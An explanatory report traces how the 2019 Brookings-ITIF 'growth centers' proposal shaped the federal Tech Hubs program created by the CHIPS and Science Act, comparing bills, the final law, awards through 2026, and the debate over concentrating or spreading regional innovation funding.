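# Brookings Metro's influence on the federal Tech Hubs program and regional AI policy

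## The 2019 proposal to build eight to ten new technology centers

The Regional Technology and Innovation Hubs program, usually called Tech Hubs, is a US federal program that supports groups of universities, companies and local governments trying to build a technology industry in their region. Congress created it in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and the Economic Development Administration (EDA), part of the Department of Commerce, runs it. Less than three years before the act, two Washington think tanks had published a plan for a similar but far more expensive program. They were Brookings Metro, the part of the Brookings Institution that studies cities and regions, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which works on science and technology policy.

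Robert Atkinson, the president of ITIF, wrote *The Case for Growth Centers* (2019) with Mark Muro, then policy director at Brookings Metro, and Jacob Whiton, a research analyst there. They asked Congress to choose eight to ten promising metro areas as "growth centers," all well away from the existing technology centers, and to support them heavily for ten years. The plan was an unusually concentrated form of place-based policy, which supports particular places rather than particular people or the whole country. They hoped that after a decade each area's technology industry could grow without help.

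### Why regions stopped catching up

For most of the twentieth century, poorer parts of the United States were catching up with richer ones. Atkinson and colleagues cite estimates that state incomes converged at 1.8% a year between 1880 and 1980, and that wages grew 1.4% faster in poorer metro areas than in richer ones between 1940 and 1980. This happened because manufacturers of standard goods competed on price, so they moved production somewhere cheaper when wages rose in the Midwest and Northeast. Highways, telephones and air conditioning made the South and West practical places to move to, and wages there then rose too. Many economists expected this convergence to continue on its own.

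The convergence of regional economies began to break down in the 1980s, which the 2019 proposal attributes to a change in which industries lead the economy. It focuses on what Brookings calls the innovation sector, 13 industries that spend more than $20,000 per worker on research and draw at least 45% of their workforce from science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). They include drug making, aerospace, software publishing and data processing. The sector holds 3% of US jobs but produces 6% of GDP and a quarter of exports. A software company spends heavily to develop a program but almost nothing to copy it. It competes on the quality of its product, so cheap land does little for it. It needs engineers who know the field, specialized suppliers and investors, and rivals close enough to learn from, and it finds them where similar companies already are. Firms and skilled workers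 become more productive when they are near one another, an effect economists call agglomeration.

Agglomeration is self-reinforcing. A growing company raises wages and hires from outside the region. The newcomers add to the local supply of skilled workers, which attracts more companies, and the extra tax revenue pays for better schools and roads. Places that lose people go through the same steps in reverse. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal described this regional process in 1957 as "cumulative causation", and the 2019 proposal draws heavily on his work.

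The data are consistent with the proposal's argument. In the 20 metro areas with the most innovation-sector jobs, which the authors call superstars, 56% of adults arriving from other states in 2017 had a bachelor's degree, compared with 36% in the three-quarters of metro areas with the fewest such jobs. Output per innovation-sector worker was $371,306 in the first group and $246,265 in the second. But these figures describe a single point in time, and productive companies may choose large metro areas rather than become productive there. The authors also plot each metro area's overall output per worker against its number of innovation jobs. On their fitted line, a metro area with twice as many innovation jobs has about 3.5% more output per worker, and the line accounts for 28% of the variation between places. They report that the link holds after controlling for local employment and education,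 but it is still a correlation, and a fairly modest one to justify spending $100 billion.

In an interview for ClearanceJobs' *Top Five Metros for Tech Job Growth* (2019), Whiton more simply attributed part of the divergence to the industries each metro area happened to specialize in. The leading areas specialized in software, web services and data hosting, the fastest-growing industries in the definition. Areas that specialized in semiconductors, chemicals or computer hardware lost share because those industries often shed workers even as their productivity rose. Whiton still expected the gap to compound, since digital services depend more on trained workers and the top regions have plenty of them.

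"The Case for Growth Centers" accepts that high costs eventually push companies out of San Francisco, but argues that they go abroad. Some American cities offer similar or greater savings. Shanghai is 35% cheaper than Boston, and Detroit is 34% cheaper. Tel Aviv is 23% cheaper than San Francisco, and Kansas City is 41% cheaper. The paper reasons that price therefore can't explain why companies choose Shanghai and Tel Aviv, which already have the engineers and suppliers they need, and that the United States lacks an affordable city that has them too. The evidence for this is thin. The prices come from a cost-of-living website, and the direct testimony about where start-ups expand comes from one venture capitalist who spoke to Atkinson.

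### What the 90% figure measures

The proposal became famous for its finding that five metro areas (San Francisco, Seattle, San Jose, Boston and San Diego) accounted for more than 90% of the growth in innovation-sector jobs between 2005 and 2017. It also found that 16 counties held a third of the sector's jobs and 41 held more than half. A week after publication, Brookings' *To counter regional divergence, we need to move from scary statistics* noted that the press had focused on the 90% figure and expressed hope that it would not overshadow the plan.

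The 90% figure is the five areas' share of net growth, which is the number of jobs added nationwide minus the number lost, so it does not mean that nine in ten new jobs went to them. They held 22.8% of the jobs in 2017, up from 17.6% in 2005.

Press Herald's *Explosion of U.S. tech jobs occurred in just five metro areas* (2019) gives the national increase as 256,063 jobs. In the authors' table, the five areas added 231,889 jobs, or 90.6% of that increase. Elsewhere, gains and losses mostly cancelled out. Raleigh and Madison each added about 12,000 jobs and Denver about 10,000, while Chicago lost 12,582 and Philadelphia 9,178. Among the 100 largest metro areas, those outside the top five that grew added roughly 123,000 jobs in total, so the top five's share is about 65% if only gains in those 100 areas are counted.

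A share of net job growth can also change widely when total growth is small, and the published shares imply that the whole sector grew by only about 8% in twelve years. If the declining areas had lost another 30,000 jobs, the five areas would have accounted for more than 100% of national growth with no additional hiring of their own.

Sixty-five percent in five places is still a high concentration, and 191 of the country's 382 metro areas lost innovation jobs. But the proposal depends on midsized inland cities being able to grow, and the 90% figure can make them look hopeless if readers take it to mean that nothing grew elsewhere. Madison, Provo, Salt Lake City, Albany and Pittsburgh all gained jobs and national share with no program to help them, and all five are on the proposal's list of candidates. Press Herald reported that the bottom 90% of metro areas had lost a third of these jobs,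 but "The Case for Growth Centers" found employment there essentially flat.

### Growth poles, and why they failed the first time

The proposal revives an older theory. In 1949 the French economist François Perroux proposed that growth starts at certain points, or growth poles, and spreads outward. As the "propulsive" firms at a pole expand, they buy more from their suppliers, who expand in turn. Planners turned this theory into a policy of investing enough in a few locations to start them growing on their own, so that the surrounding areas would grow too.

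Governments tried versions of this idea in the 1960s and 1970s and had mostly given up by the 1980s. Atkinson and colleagues blame the execution. Officials chose places too depressed and isolated to ever sustain an industry. The programs had modest budgets and often ended early, and political pressure spread the money across many places. Their main example is the Appalachian Regional Commission, a federal body for the mountain region of the eastern United States. It took up the idea in the 1960s, but spent mostly on highways and favored weak places inside Appalachia over promising metro areas next to it.

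Every earlier attempt may well have been too small or badly aimed, but that explanation is also convenient, because it means none of them is evidence for or against the growth-pole theory. The 2019 proposal itself describes the growth-pole vision as "never fully implemented".

The 2019 proposal reverses each of the old choices. The national government would act, since states and cities lack the money and mostly compete with one another. It would fund research and skills before roads, and it would choose a few places that were already close to success. Muro told Axios, in *Kick-starting tech hubs beyond the usual-suspect cities*, that the aim was not to put "300 troubled places on a Silicon Valley pathway".

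### What each growth center would get

Research money makes up most of the package. In 2017 the San Francisco Bay Area received $3.3 billion in federal research funding, Boston $2.9 billion and North Carolina's Research Triangle $2.7 billion. Pittsburgh received $1.3 billion and St. Louis $800 million. Based on these figures, the proposal sets a target of $2 billion a year for each growth center by the tenth year. A typical winner would start at about $750 million, so it would need another $1.25 billion a year to reach the target.

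Universities cannot absorb that much at once, so the government would close 10% of the gap in the first year, 20% in the second, and so on up to 100% in the tenth. In billions of dollars, the extra funding for one metro area over the decade is then:

1.25 × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + … + 1.0) = 1.25 × 5.5 = 6.875

Funding for each growth center would average $687.5 million a year, rising from $125 million in the first year to $1.25 billion in the last. The plan's summary gives this as "up to $700 million a year", which is close to the average but well below the maximum. Ten centers would cost a little under $69 billion. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, would give the grants to institutions rather than individual scientists, and the universities would have to build up fields that matched local industry.

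Around this the authors arranged a long list of preferences, all of them limited to ten years:

- Companies less than ten years old would pay lower capital gains taxes or none, and firms of any age could write off new equipment in full in the year they bought it.
- Companies that paid for research at a local university, hospital or federal laboratory would get a flat 30% tax credit.
- Congress would raise the annual cap on H-1B visas, which admit skilled foreign workers, from 65,000 to 75,000 and reserve the extra 10,000 for jobs in growth centers.
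- Each area would receive $5 million a year for technical training, along with priority for federal small-business research grants, surplus federal land and transport money.

The most unusual item in "The Case for Growth Centers" is an antitrust exemption that would let companies plan their expansions together. When Amazon invited bids for a second headquarters, 238 places applied, and the company chose New York and Washington. A midsized city would have been a gamble, because Amazon might have been the only large technology employer there. Every company that faces this choice alone reasons the same way, so none of them moves, even if all would do well by moving together. "The Case for Growth Centers" proposed that Congress amend the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 to legalize this joint planning, through "investment location partnerships". It envisioned the 50 largest advanced-industry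 firms agreeing to add jobs in the new centers. The law would still forbid companies to agree to stay out of one another's territory, a risk the paper considered low.

"The Case for Growth Centers" put the cost at about $100 billion over ten years for ten areas. The items in its cost appendix add up to nearly $110 billion, assuming the "$674 billion" printed for capital gains relief should be $674 million, which is roughly what its method yields. Research and the equipment write-off ($24.1 billion) make up most of the total. Jason Rittenberg, who reviewed the plan for SSTI, an organization that follows regional innovation policy, wrote that $10 billion a year roughly equaled NSF's entire research spending plus all federal small-business research awards.

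EDA had only a small part in the proposal. Its funding had fallen from more than $3.5 billion in 1978 (about $14 billion in 2019 dollars) to an authorization, the most that Congress may provide, of $300 million. The proposal would have raised one of EDA's grant programs from about $20 million to $100 million a year and sent the increase to the growth centers. Another Commerce Department agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would have run the competition. NIST sets technical standards and had already run programs for advanced industry.

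NIST would invite proposals from metro areas. Each would apply through a regional authority and commit to reforms in schools, land use and university licensing of inventions. A panel of outside experts would score and rank the applicants in open meetings. Nobody who lived in an applicant area or had a financial interest could serve on it. The panel was modeled on the commission that closed military bases after the Cold War, which limited the influence of Congress and the White House. "The Case for Growth Centers" says that political pressure scattered the growth-pole money of the 1960s, and it relies mainly on the panel to prevent a repeat.

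### The index and the 35 candidates

To show that enough good candidates existed, the authors scored the country's metro areas with an eligibility index. It combines four measures, each put on a common scale so that an average area gets zero:

Index = 0.3 × (share of adults with a bachelor's degree) + 0.3 × (university STEM research spending per resident) + 0.2 × (patents per 100,000 residents) + 0.2 × (STEM doctorates per 100,000 residents)

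To qualify, an area needed a score above zero, at least 500,000 residents, and at least 0.5% of its jobs in the innovation sector. "The Case for Growth Centers" ruled out New York, Los Angeles and Washington, and allowed other superstar areas only if their population or economy had grown more slowly than the nation's since 2010. It also excluded any area within 100 miles of an existing center, which removed Baltimore, Philadelphia and Worcester.

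Thirty-five areas passed, with Madison, Wisconsin, far in front. The table shows the top five, one area from further down, and the national figures.

| Metro area | University STEM research per resident | Patents per 100,000 | Adults with a bachelor's degree | STEM doctorates per 100,000 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madison, WI | $1,689 | 71.1 | 45.9% | 80.8 | 1.63 |
| Minneapolis-St. Paul, MN-WI | $245 | 97.1 | 41.7% | 11.3 | 0.68 |
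| Albany, NY | $269 | 124.0 | 37.2% | 19.5 | 0.66 |
| Lexington, KY | $718 | 36.1 | 37.5% | 29.3 | 0.58 |
| Rochester, NY | $371 | 113.0 | 34.1% | 15.0 | 0.53 |
| Des Moines, IA (21st) | $0 | 35.0 | 36.6% | 0.0 | 0.13 |
| All US metro areas | $216 | 48.1 | 34.0% | 10.6 | |

"The Case for Growth Centers" offers its list of 35 areas "for demonstration purposes only". It counts 19 states, though the areas' principal cities lie in 23. Rittenberg pointed out that four of the areas (Minneapolis, Portland, Chicago and St. Louis) are also on the paper's list of superstars; the slow-growth rule readmitted them. Des Moines qualifies with no university STEM research, although the program would send more than 60% of its money through universities. Rittenberg asked whether cities without a major research institution should be eligible, and whether NSF, which deals mostly with universities, should handle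 all the research money. He also calculated that if the ten highest-scoring areas won and every one succeeded, only about 3% more of the US population would live in an innovation hub.

Atkinson and colleagues acknowledged that candidates were scarce in the Plains states and the Deep South. North and South Dakota, Montana, Kansas, Oklahoma and Mississippi had no university among the top 100 for technology transfer, which means turning research into products. They thought this "all but precludes" a growth center in those states. Ohio had four such universities and five candidate cities. The plan needed an act of Congress, and the six states without a top-100 university elect twelve US senators. Atkinson and colleagues advised the states left out to start building strong institutions with their own money.

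## How much of the Tech Hubs law came from Brookings

The Tech Hubs program became law on August 9, 2022, two years and eight months after the growth centers report, and both think tanks have claimed a part in it. When the Biden administration named the first 31 hubs in October 2023, ITIF said it had "made the initial proposal" for them and put the joint report at the top of its reading list. Brookings' *Senate Republicans and Democrats agree*, from June 2021, was more modest, crediting "arguments and ideas" from Brookings and from two professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Jonathan Gruber and Simon Johnson. Times Higher Education's *US backing for university-led regional technology hubs 'notable'* also traced the plans then before Congress to the two think tanks and the two economists.

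Gruber and Johnson's book *Jump-Starting America* came out in April 2019, eight months before the Brookings-ITIF report. It proposed that the federal government spend about $100 billion more a year on research and use the money to build new technology hubs around the country, and it listed 102 urban areas that could compete to host one. If ITIF's claim to the "initial" proposal is based on the joint report, the claim is wrong, because the book came first. Brookings's version deserves more trust because an organization gains nothing by sharing credit with a rival plan.

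Still, credit claimed afterwards is weak evidence, and Times Higher Education interviewed Muro for its article. The wording of the bills is better evidence because anyone can compare it with the report's.

### The bill that copied the plan

Atkinson and Muro presented their plan at the US Capitol on December 11, 2019. ITIF's event notice, *Spreading Tech Hubs to More of America* (2019), lists Senators Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, as honorary co-hosts. The two senators co-chaired the Senate Competitiveness Caucus.

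Eight months later, Coons and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, announced a bill to do roughly what the report recommended. Moran did not join them. His state, Kansas, was one of six where a growth center was all but impossible, according to the report. The announcement, *Sens. Coons, Durbin announce legislation to expand federal R&D, extend tech economy* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2020), cited the five metro areas that accounted for 90% of innovation-sector growth and put the bill's cost at $80 billion over nine years.

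U.S. Congress' *Innovation Centers Acceleration Act* (2021), which the two senators introduced that March, closely follows the report. It provides for nine "innovation centers," each a metro area of at least 500,000 people, the same minimum the report set. It defines innovation-sector jobs by a list of 13 industries. Its first test for applicants uses the four measures in the report's eligibility index, but counts all STEM degrees instead of doctorates.

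The research money matches even more exactly. The bill authorizes extra funding for NSF that rises in equal steps to $9.99 billion in 2030, and extra funding for the National Institutes of Health that rises to $1.26 billion. Divided among nine centers, the last year's money in billions of dollars is:

(9.99 + 1.26) ÷ 9 = 1.25

The report's plan also reached $1.25 billion a year for each center. The bill's drafters almost certainly took the number from the report. They also kept the gradual increase in funding, raising it by ninths rather than tenths.

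They did not keep everything. The report relied on outside experts, scoring applicants in open meetings, to keep politics out of the choice. The bill gives the choice to 15 federal officials voting by secret ballot, and lets party leaders in Congress appoint eight nonvoting members. It also drops the rule against places within 100 miles of an existing center and instead excludes the nine metro areas with the most innovation jobs. The 100-mile rule had removed Philadelphia, whose metro area extends into Coons's Delaware, and the Greater Philadelphia Chamber of Commerce was among the bill's endorsers. (Philadelphia would still have been out if it ranked in the top nine.)

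Brookings's metropolitan program and ITIF also endorsed the bill, and Muro and Atkinson both supplied quotations for the announcement. Endorsements are weak evidence of where a bill came from, since the American Chemical Society also endorsed this one and nobody credits it with the idea. The copied design is much stronger evidence, because it shows that a senator's staff worked from the report. But it shows influence only over this bill, which Congress never passed.

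### A statistic in the bill that moved

The law grew out of the Endless Frontier Act, which Senators Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced on May 21, 2020, three months before Coons and Durbin announced their bill. Representatives Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher introduced a House version the next day. According to the Association of American Universities' *Revised Summary of Endless Frontier Act S3832*, the act's main purpose was to give a new technology directorate at NSF $100 billion over five years. Regional technology hubs, funded by the Commerce Department, were a smaller addition.

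The Brookings statistic appears in the act's findings, the part of a bill that explains why Congress should act. Both the 2021 Senate text and the House version, H.R. 2731, state that five metro areas generated more than 90% of innovation-sector job growth "in the last 15 years." The term "innovation sector" and the five metro areas leave little doubt that Brookings was the source. The drafters were careless with the figure, which covers only twelve years in the report.

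A borrowed statistic shows that somebody on the staff had read the report, or had read about it, but not that they wanted its remedy. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Regional Technology and Innovation Hubs* (2022), a briefing from Congress's nonpartisan research staff, mentions researchers who wanted to direct more innovation money to rural and disadvantaged communities outside metro areas, and immediately quotes the Brookings-ITIF finding that 16 counties hold a third of innovation jobs. The Brookings-ITIF report used that finding to argue for backing a few promising metro areas, which is close to the opposite policy.

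A Senate committee struck the finding in 2021, and the program's section of the federal code contains no findings.

When Schumer and Young reintroduced their act in April 2021, ITIF welcomed its hubs as "drawing on policy recommendations from ITIF and Brookings." The Biden administration had proposed its own regional innovation hubs a month earlier in its infrastructure plan, the American Jobs Plan. Because several groups of politicians were pursuing similar programs at once, it is hard to argue that no hubs program would have advanced without the 2019 report.

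### From ten hubs to twenty

According to Brookings's 2021 account, the bill originally provided for 8 to 10 hubs, which is also the range in Brookings's own report. The version reintroduced in April 2021 provided for 10 to 15, and later versions provided for more. The table shows the number at each stage and the average each hub could receive if Congress fully funded the program and the government chose the minimum number of hubs.

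| Stage | Number of hubs | Money | Average per hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth centers report, December 2019 | 8 to 10 | about $100 billion over 10 years, for ten | $10 billion |
| Coons-Durbin bill, March 2021 | 9 | $80 billion over 9 years | $8.9 billion |
| Endless Frontier Act, April 2021 | 10 to 15 | $10 billion over 5 years | $0.7 to $1 billion |
| Senate bill, June 2021 | at least 18 | $10 billion over 5 years | $0.56 billion |
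| House bill, February 2022 | at least 10 | $6.85 billion over 5 years | $0.69 billion |
| Tech Hubs law, August 2022 | at least 20 | $10 billion over 5 years | $0.5 billion |

The Senate raised the number of hubs to 18 in the bill it passed 68 to 32 on June 8, 2021. Brookings attributes the increase to senators from smaller states, who wanted more towns and rural areas to get some of the money, and describes a "fierce debate" over the program's geography. Even if 15 hubs each went to a different state, 35 states, with 70 senators, would have none. A competition won on research strength would also favor large university cities, which many small states lack. The new rule guaranteed every part of the country a share by requiring at least three hubs in each of EDA's six regions, for a total of at least 18. The bill's leaders had good reason to agree, since most legislation needs 60 votes to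 get through the Senate and the hubs were $10 billion of a $200 billion package.

The table suggests that the small states caused only a minor part of the gap between the report and the law. When the Senate raised the number of hubs from 10 or 15 to 20 on the same budget, the average hub's money fell by between a quarter and a half. It had already fallen much further, from nearly $9 billion in the Coons-Durbin bill to $1 billion or less in the Endless Frontier Act, which set the hub budget at $10 billion. The 2019 plan would have spent most of its money on research in the new centers. Schumer and Young also wanted about $100 billion for research, but they gave it to NSF for the country as a whole and left the hubs with a separate, much smaller fund.

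Khanna and four colleagues from both parties introduced the House's own bill, the Regional Innovation Act, in July 2021, and the House passed a version of the program as part of a larger bill in February 2022. That version required only ten hubs. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's account of the bill, *Regional Innovation Act of 2021* (2022), describes high-tech industry as increasingly concentrated in a small number of cities, much as the 2019 report does. But it does not mention any Brookings work in its background section, its lists of hearing witnesses or its statement of the committee's views. It traces the bill to a program that the committee wrote for EDA in 2010. None of the eight witnesses at the committee's two 2021 hearings came from Brookings or ITIF. One witness, Dan Berglund, ran SSTI, the organization for which Rittenberg had reviewed the growth centers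 plan.

The missing citation is only weak evidence against Brookings's influence. Committee reports don't have to cite their influences the way academic papers do, and Khanna, who helped write the House bill, had sponsored the Endless Frontier Act in the House, so he had probably come across the Brookings report's argument. The committee's account does show that the House had a tradition of its own to draw on.

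The House committee was also firmer than the final law about excluding leading technology centers, a point from the 2019 plan. Its bill told the Commerce Department to focus on places "that are not leading technology centers," and the committee explained that it meant to bar those centers from grants altogether, but not mid-level ones. The Senate bill contained the same phrase.

### What the law kept and what it left out

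The program's rules are now in the U.S. Code's *Regional Technology and Innovation Hub Program*, section 3722a of title 15. Apart from the numbers already given, they compare with the 2019 plan as follows:

| Feature | Growth centers report | Tech Hubs law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can win | A metro area, through a regional authority | A consortium of universities, governments, companies, development groups and labor or training organizations |
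| Who runs it | NIST, with a panel of outside experts | EDA, in coordination with NIST |
| Minimum population | 500,000 | None |
| Leading centers | Excluded, with places within 100 miles | Not excluded |
| Tax and visa tools | Several tax breaks and 10,000 extra visas a year | None |
| Regional and rural quotas | None | Several |

The phrase about leading technology centers did not make it into the code, and even specialists have missed this. *Regional Innovation* (Lawhorn, Gallo and colleagues, 2023), another study by Congress's research staff, states that the law requires hubs in areas that are not leading centers. Lawhorn and colleagues may have carried the phrase over from the earlier bills.

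The law departs furthest from the plan in its distribution rules. The Commerce Department must designate at least 20 hubs if Congress provides enough money. It must seek to place at least three in each of the six EDA regions, and to add two more chosen on factors that include their "likelihood of success." All applicants go through a merit review, but only the last two places are free of a regional target. Summaries often get this rule slightly wrong. University of Iowa (2024), for instance, describes three hubs per region as a requirement, when the department only has to seek that many.

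Further quotas apply across the regions:

- At least a third of the hubs must significantly benefit a small or rural community, which the law defines as a metro area of no more than 250,000 people or somewhere smaller.
- At least a third must include a member from a state or territory that qualifies for a special NSF program for places that win little federal research money.
- At least one must have its headquarters in such a state that also has no urban area of more than 250,000 people.

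The last of these rules reserves a hub for a state where no city could have met the report's population floor.

The law also limits how much money any one place can get. A hub's first grant cannot exceed $150 million. After renewals, no hub may receive more than 10% of all the implementation money, which would be $995 million if Congress provided everything it authorized. The report proposed spending about ten times that on each growth center. Hubs may spend their grants on training workers, helping start-ups, testing technologies and constructing buildings, but the law has no equivalent of the steady increase in university research funding that the report proposed.

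A few parts of the plan survived in the law. The government holds a national competition, regions apply with their own strategies, and the stated purposes include greater "geographic diversity of innovation." Gruber and Johnson also proposed a competition for new hubs, so it's unclear from these features which plan Congress was following. The features distinctive to the Brookings-ITIF plan, such as the 500,000 floor and the research target, appear in the Coons-Durbin bill but not in the law.

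### Older ties between Brookings and EDA

Brookings may also have influenced the program through its earlier work on regional clusters, which are groups of related companies, suppliers and universities in one area. It promoted clusters for years before it turned to growth centers. Lawhorn and colleagues cite two of its papers. In *Clusters and Competitiveness* (2008), Karen Mills, Elisabeth Reynolds and Andrew Reamer argued for a new federal role in supporting clusters. Muro and Bruce Katz took up the theme in *The New "Cluster Moment"* in September 2010.

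Federal policy also turned to regional clusters at about the same time. In 2009 the Obama administration included them in its national innovation strategy, and Mills became head of the Small Business Administration, which later ran a cluster program. A January 2011 law gave EDA a Regional Innovation Program that included grants for clusters. The House committee traced its hubs bill to that program. Congress placed the Tech Hubs section directly after the program's section in the same statute and borrowed one of its definitions.

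The order of events is consistent with Brookings having helped to shape EDA's programs, and Mills's appointment links the think tank's work to the government, though at a different agency. But Brookings did not invent the idea of clusters, which the Harvard economist Michael Porter had popularized well before 2008, and Lawhorn and colleagues note that states and cities had used similar strategies for decades. EDA also had recent experience of its own by the time the law passed. In July 2021 it had set aside $1 billion of pandemic recovery money for the Build Back Better Regional Challenge, a competition for regional clusters.

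Brookings also argued for a stronger EDA in a paper by Amy Liu and colleagues, published on June 27, 2022, six weeks before the Tech Hubs law. The paper came too late to explain why EDA got the program, because the Senate bill already put EDA in charge when the Congressional Research Service described it in May. The growth centers report had proposed that NIST run the competition.

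## Whether the money should go to a few regions, many regions or none

By July 2026 EDA had awarded or promised 18 hubs $673 million of the $10 billion the Tech Hubs law authorized. It had also rerun one of its two competitions from the start.

### The awards and the canceled round

EDA designated 31 regional consortia as Tech Hubs on October 23, 2023. A designation brings no money but allows a consortium to compete for an implementation award, the grant that pays for its projects. EDA's *Regional Technology and Innovation Hubs (Tech Hubs)* records a total of $504 million for 12 of the 31 on July 2, 2024, and $500,000 for each of the other 19 to keep their plans going. The 12 awards ranged from $19 million to $51 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facts and Figures* (2024).

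In the last days of the Biden administration, in January 2025, EDA announced about $210 million for six more hubs. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, canceled those awards in May, calling the process behind them "rushed, opaque, and unfair" (FedScoop, *Commerce selects six Tech Hubs winners for re-awarded funds*). In a longer statement, he promised to put national security, project quality and benefit to the taxpayer first (Ballard 2025, *Department of Commerce rescinds six Tech Hubs awards*). He added that the decision was "not an indictment of the work" the hubs were doing and invited them to compete again.

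The new competition was open to the 19 designated hubs without an implementation award. On July 20, 2026, EDA said it intended to give $169 million to six of them. Only two, in Missouri and Maine, had also won in January 2025. Missouri's award rose from $29 million to $38 million and Maine's fell from $22 million to $20 million. Hubs in Alabama, Oregon and Vermont lost their awards, as did one shared by Washington and Idaho. EDA left $51 million of the available $220 million unused and did not respond when FedScoop asked about it.

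The cancellation had frustrated the program's supporters, but they welcomed the new awards. Muro told FedScoop that the awards showed Trump "remains committed to what is in fact a bipartisan project." Rittenberg, now a consultant on regional strategy, was also glad but pointed out that the two repeat winners had lost a year and a half of work.

It is hard to say whether the second round was fairer than the first. Senator Susan Collins, the Maine Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, which writes EDA's budget, said that she and her staff helped the University of Maine and its partners adjust their application after the cancellation. Ripon Advance's *Maine's Tech Hub nabs $20M federal award with Collins' support* (2026) also quotes Lutnick praising her as "a tireless champion" of the hub. Party can't explain every decision, since Alabama has two Republican senators and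 lost its award. But Atkinson and colleagues had proposed their outside panel to prevent involvement like Collins's.

### What Congress has provided

Congress appropriated $623 million for the program between fiscal years 2023 and 2026 and allowed up to $500 million more from an auction of radio spectrum, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EDA* (2026). Together these amounts are at most 11% of the authorization. EDA says the program had received "over $800M" by July 2026, which probably includes only part of the auction money.

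Most of the appropriated money came in the first year. For 2026 Congress provided $41 million, which the Senate Appropriations Committee described as enough for two implementation grants. Skinner had already written in *Modest Tech Hubs funding included in FY 2026 appropriation bills* that the $50 million and $60 million in the House and Senate drafts fell far short of the original vision. The final figure was lower than both. A House committee has approved another $41 million for 2027. The White House has twice asked Congress for money to close EDA. Congress instead gave the agency $466 million in 2026, but EDA's staff has shrunk from 324 in 2023 to 190.

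The authorization expires at the end of fiscal year 2027, so the next Congress has to decide whether to renew it. By Rittenberg's count, fewer than ten of the 41 Republicans who voted for the CHIPS and Science Act will still be in office in January (Wink 2026, *The CHIPS and Science coalition is mostly gone. Its programs are not*).

Some consortia have found federal money outside the Tech Hubs program. In October 2026 EDA announced $24.8 million for a manufacturing group in southern and southwestern Virginia that calls itself Tech Hub. The money came from a fund for places damaged by Hurricane Helene, according to All Virginia News' *Virginia advanced manufacturing tech hub to receive $24.8 million federal grant* (2026). The group had won only a $500,000 planning grant from the Tech Hubs program, but its hurricane grant is larger than Maine's implementation award.

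### A hundredfold difference in scale

The simplest way to compare the 2019 plan with the program is to work out the money per place per year.

| | Total | Places | Years | Per place per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth centers proposal | $100 billion | 10 | 10 | $1 billion |
| Tech Hubs law, if fully funded | $10 billion | 20 | 5 | $100 million |
| Implementation awards to July 2026 | $673 million | 18 | 5 | $7.5 million |

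These figures are based on equal shares, are not adjusted for inflation, and exclude local matching funds. The 2019 total includes tax breaks as well as grants. The last row includes the six awards that EDA "intends" to make and is based on every hub spending its money over the full five years. If hubs spent it in three years, the average would be $12.5 million a year.

The gap remains large even after these adjustments. Madison's universities spent about $1.1 billion on science and engineering research in 2017, based on the per-resident figure in the 2019 report, so an average Tech Hubs award would increase that spending by less than 1%. Even if EDA had given all $673 million to one hub, that hub would have received about $135 million a year, only slightly more than a growth center's research funding in its first year, when that funding is lowest.

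### Where the awards went

Seven of the 18 funded hubs are based in metro areas on the 2019 list of 35 candidates. The 2024 winners included hubs in Madison, Akron, Indianapolis and Columbia, South Carolina, and one covering Buffalo, Rochester and Syracuse. The 2026 round added Chicago and Kansas City. An eighth hub, for quantum technology, is led from Denver but extends to Albuquerque, also on the list. Only one of the six canceled awards, Birmingham's, was for a listed metro area, so the second competition moved the program slightly closer to the 2019 list.

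The 35 areas are about 9% of the country's metro areas, so seven out of 18 is well above what would be expected by chance. But the 35 are also large places with research universities, and such places would do well in almost any technology competition.

The 2019 report nearly ruled out six states. Montana and Oklahoma now each have their own funded hub, and Kansas shares the Kansas City hub with Missouri. North Dakota, South Dakota and Mississippi have none.

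### The case for fewer and larger hubs

The argument for concentration assumes that a region needs a minimum amount of money before a local industry can grow on its own. A smaller grant may help a laboratory or a training program, but the region still won't attract more companies. On this view, enough money to create one new technology center would create none if it were split evenly among ten regions.

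ITIF, which helped inspire the program, has made this case against it. Its *Tech Hubs or Tech Dispersion?* found that the hubs of four federal agencies reached 48 states, with at least six awards for quantum technology and 22 for biotechnology. ITIF asked Congress to raise funding and cut the combined list of EDA and National Science Foundation (NSF) hubs to no more than 15. It also proposed dropping fields with little bearing on competition with China, including agriculture, clean technology and wood products. EDA has since promised $20 million to Maine's forest products hub.

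The 48-state figure exaggerates the spread. ITIF counted a state if a hub served any part of it, and eight Defense Department hubs alone account for 44 states. It also counted all 31 of EDA's designated hubs, most of which had no implementation award at the time. ITIF also said Congress appropriated "5 percent" of the $10 billion authorization, "$200 million," which can't be right because 5% would be $500 million. The Congressional Research Service put the amount at $541 million by August 2024.

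The trend still supports ITIF's argument. NSF had ten regional programs, called Engines, when ITIF counted them, and it named 12 more in July 2026. The two agencies have now backed about 40 consortia. In *The US government is running the biggest pro-entrepreneurship experiment in American history*, Wink (2026) puts recent federal spending on such coalitions at $2.75 billion across roughly 150 awards. That sum would have funded one growth center for less than three years.

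That comparison also shows the weakness of ITIF's remedy. Cutting the number of EDA's hubs from 18 to 15 would raise average funding per hub from $7.5 million a year to $9 million. Concentrating the money makes a significant difference only if Congress also provides much more of it, and a plan with fewer winners gives fewer members a reason to vote for it.

### The case for spreading the money

Taxpayers across the country pay for a federal program, but most don't live near a likely growth center, and many can't easily move to one. A smaller grant may also do more good in a region with almost no research money than in one that already has a billion dollars of it. Nobody knows which regions will succeed, so the government risks less on each choice if it backs 20 places instead of eight.

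By EDA's count, ten of the 12 hubs it funded in 2024 will serve small and rural communities, and four have tribal governments as members. But a hub in a large city can count as serving rural communities if it includes a few rural counties.

Atkinson and colleagues conceded in 2019 that people in places left out would be right to call their plan uneven, but argued that the existing "fair" process, "in which many different places get minor help," was not working. They also expected nearby towns to gain from commuting and from selling to companies in the growth centers. They thought the most distressed places needed different programs. Congress took a similar view in the CHIPS and Science Act, which also created the Recompete program for areas where too few working-age people have jobs. The program has received $218 million of the $1 billion authorized.

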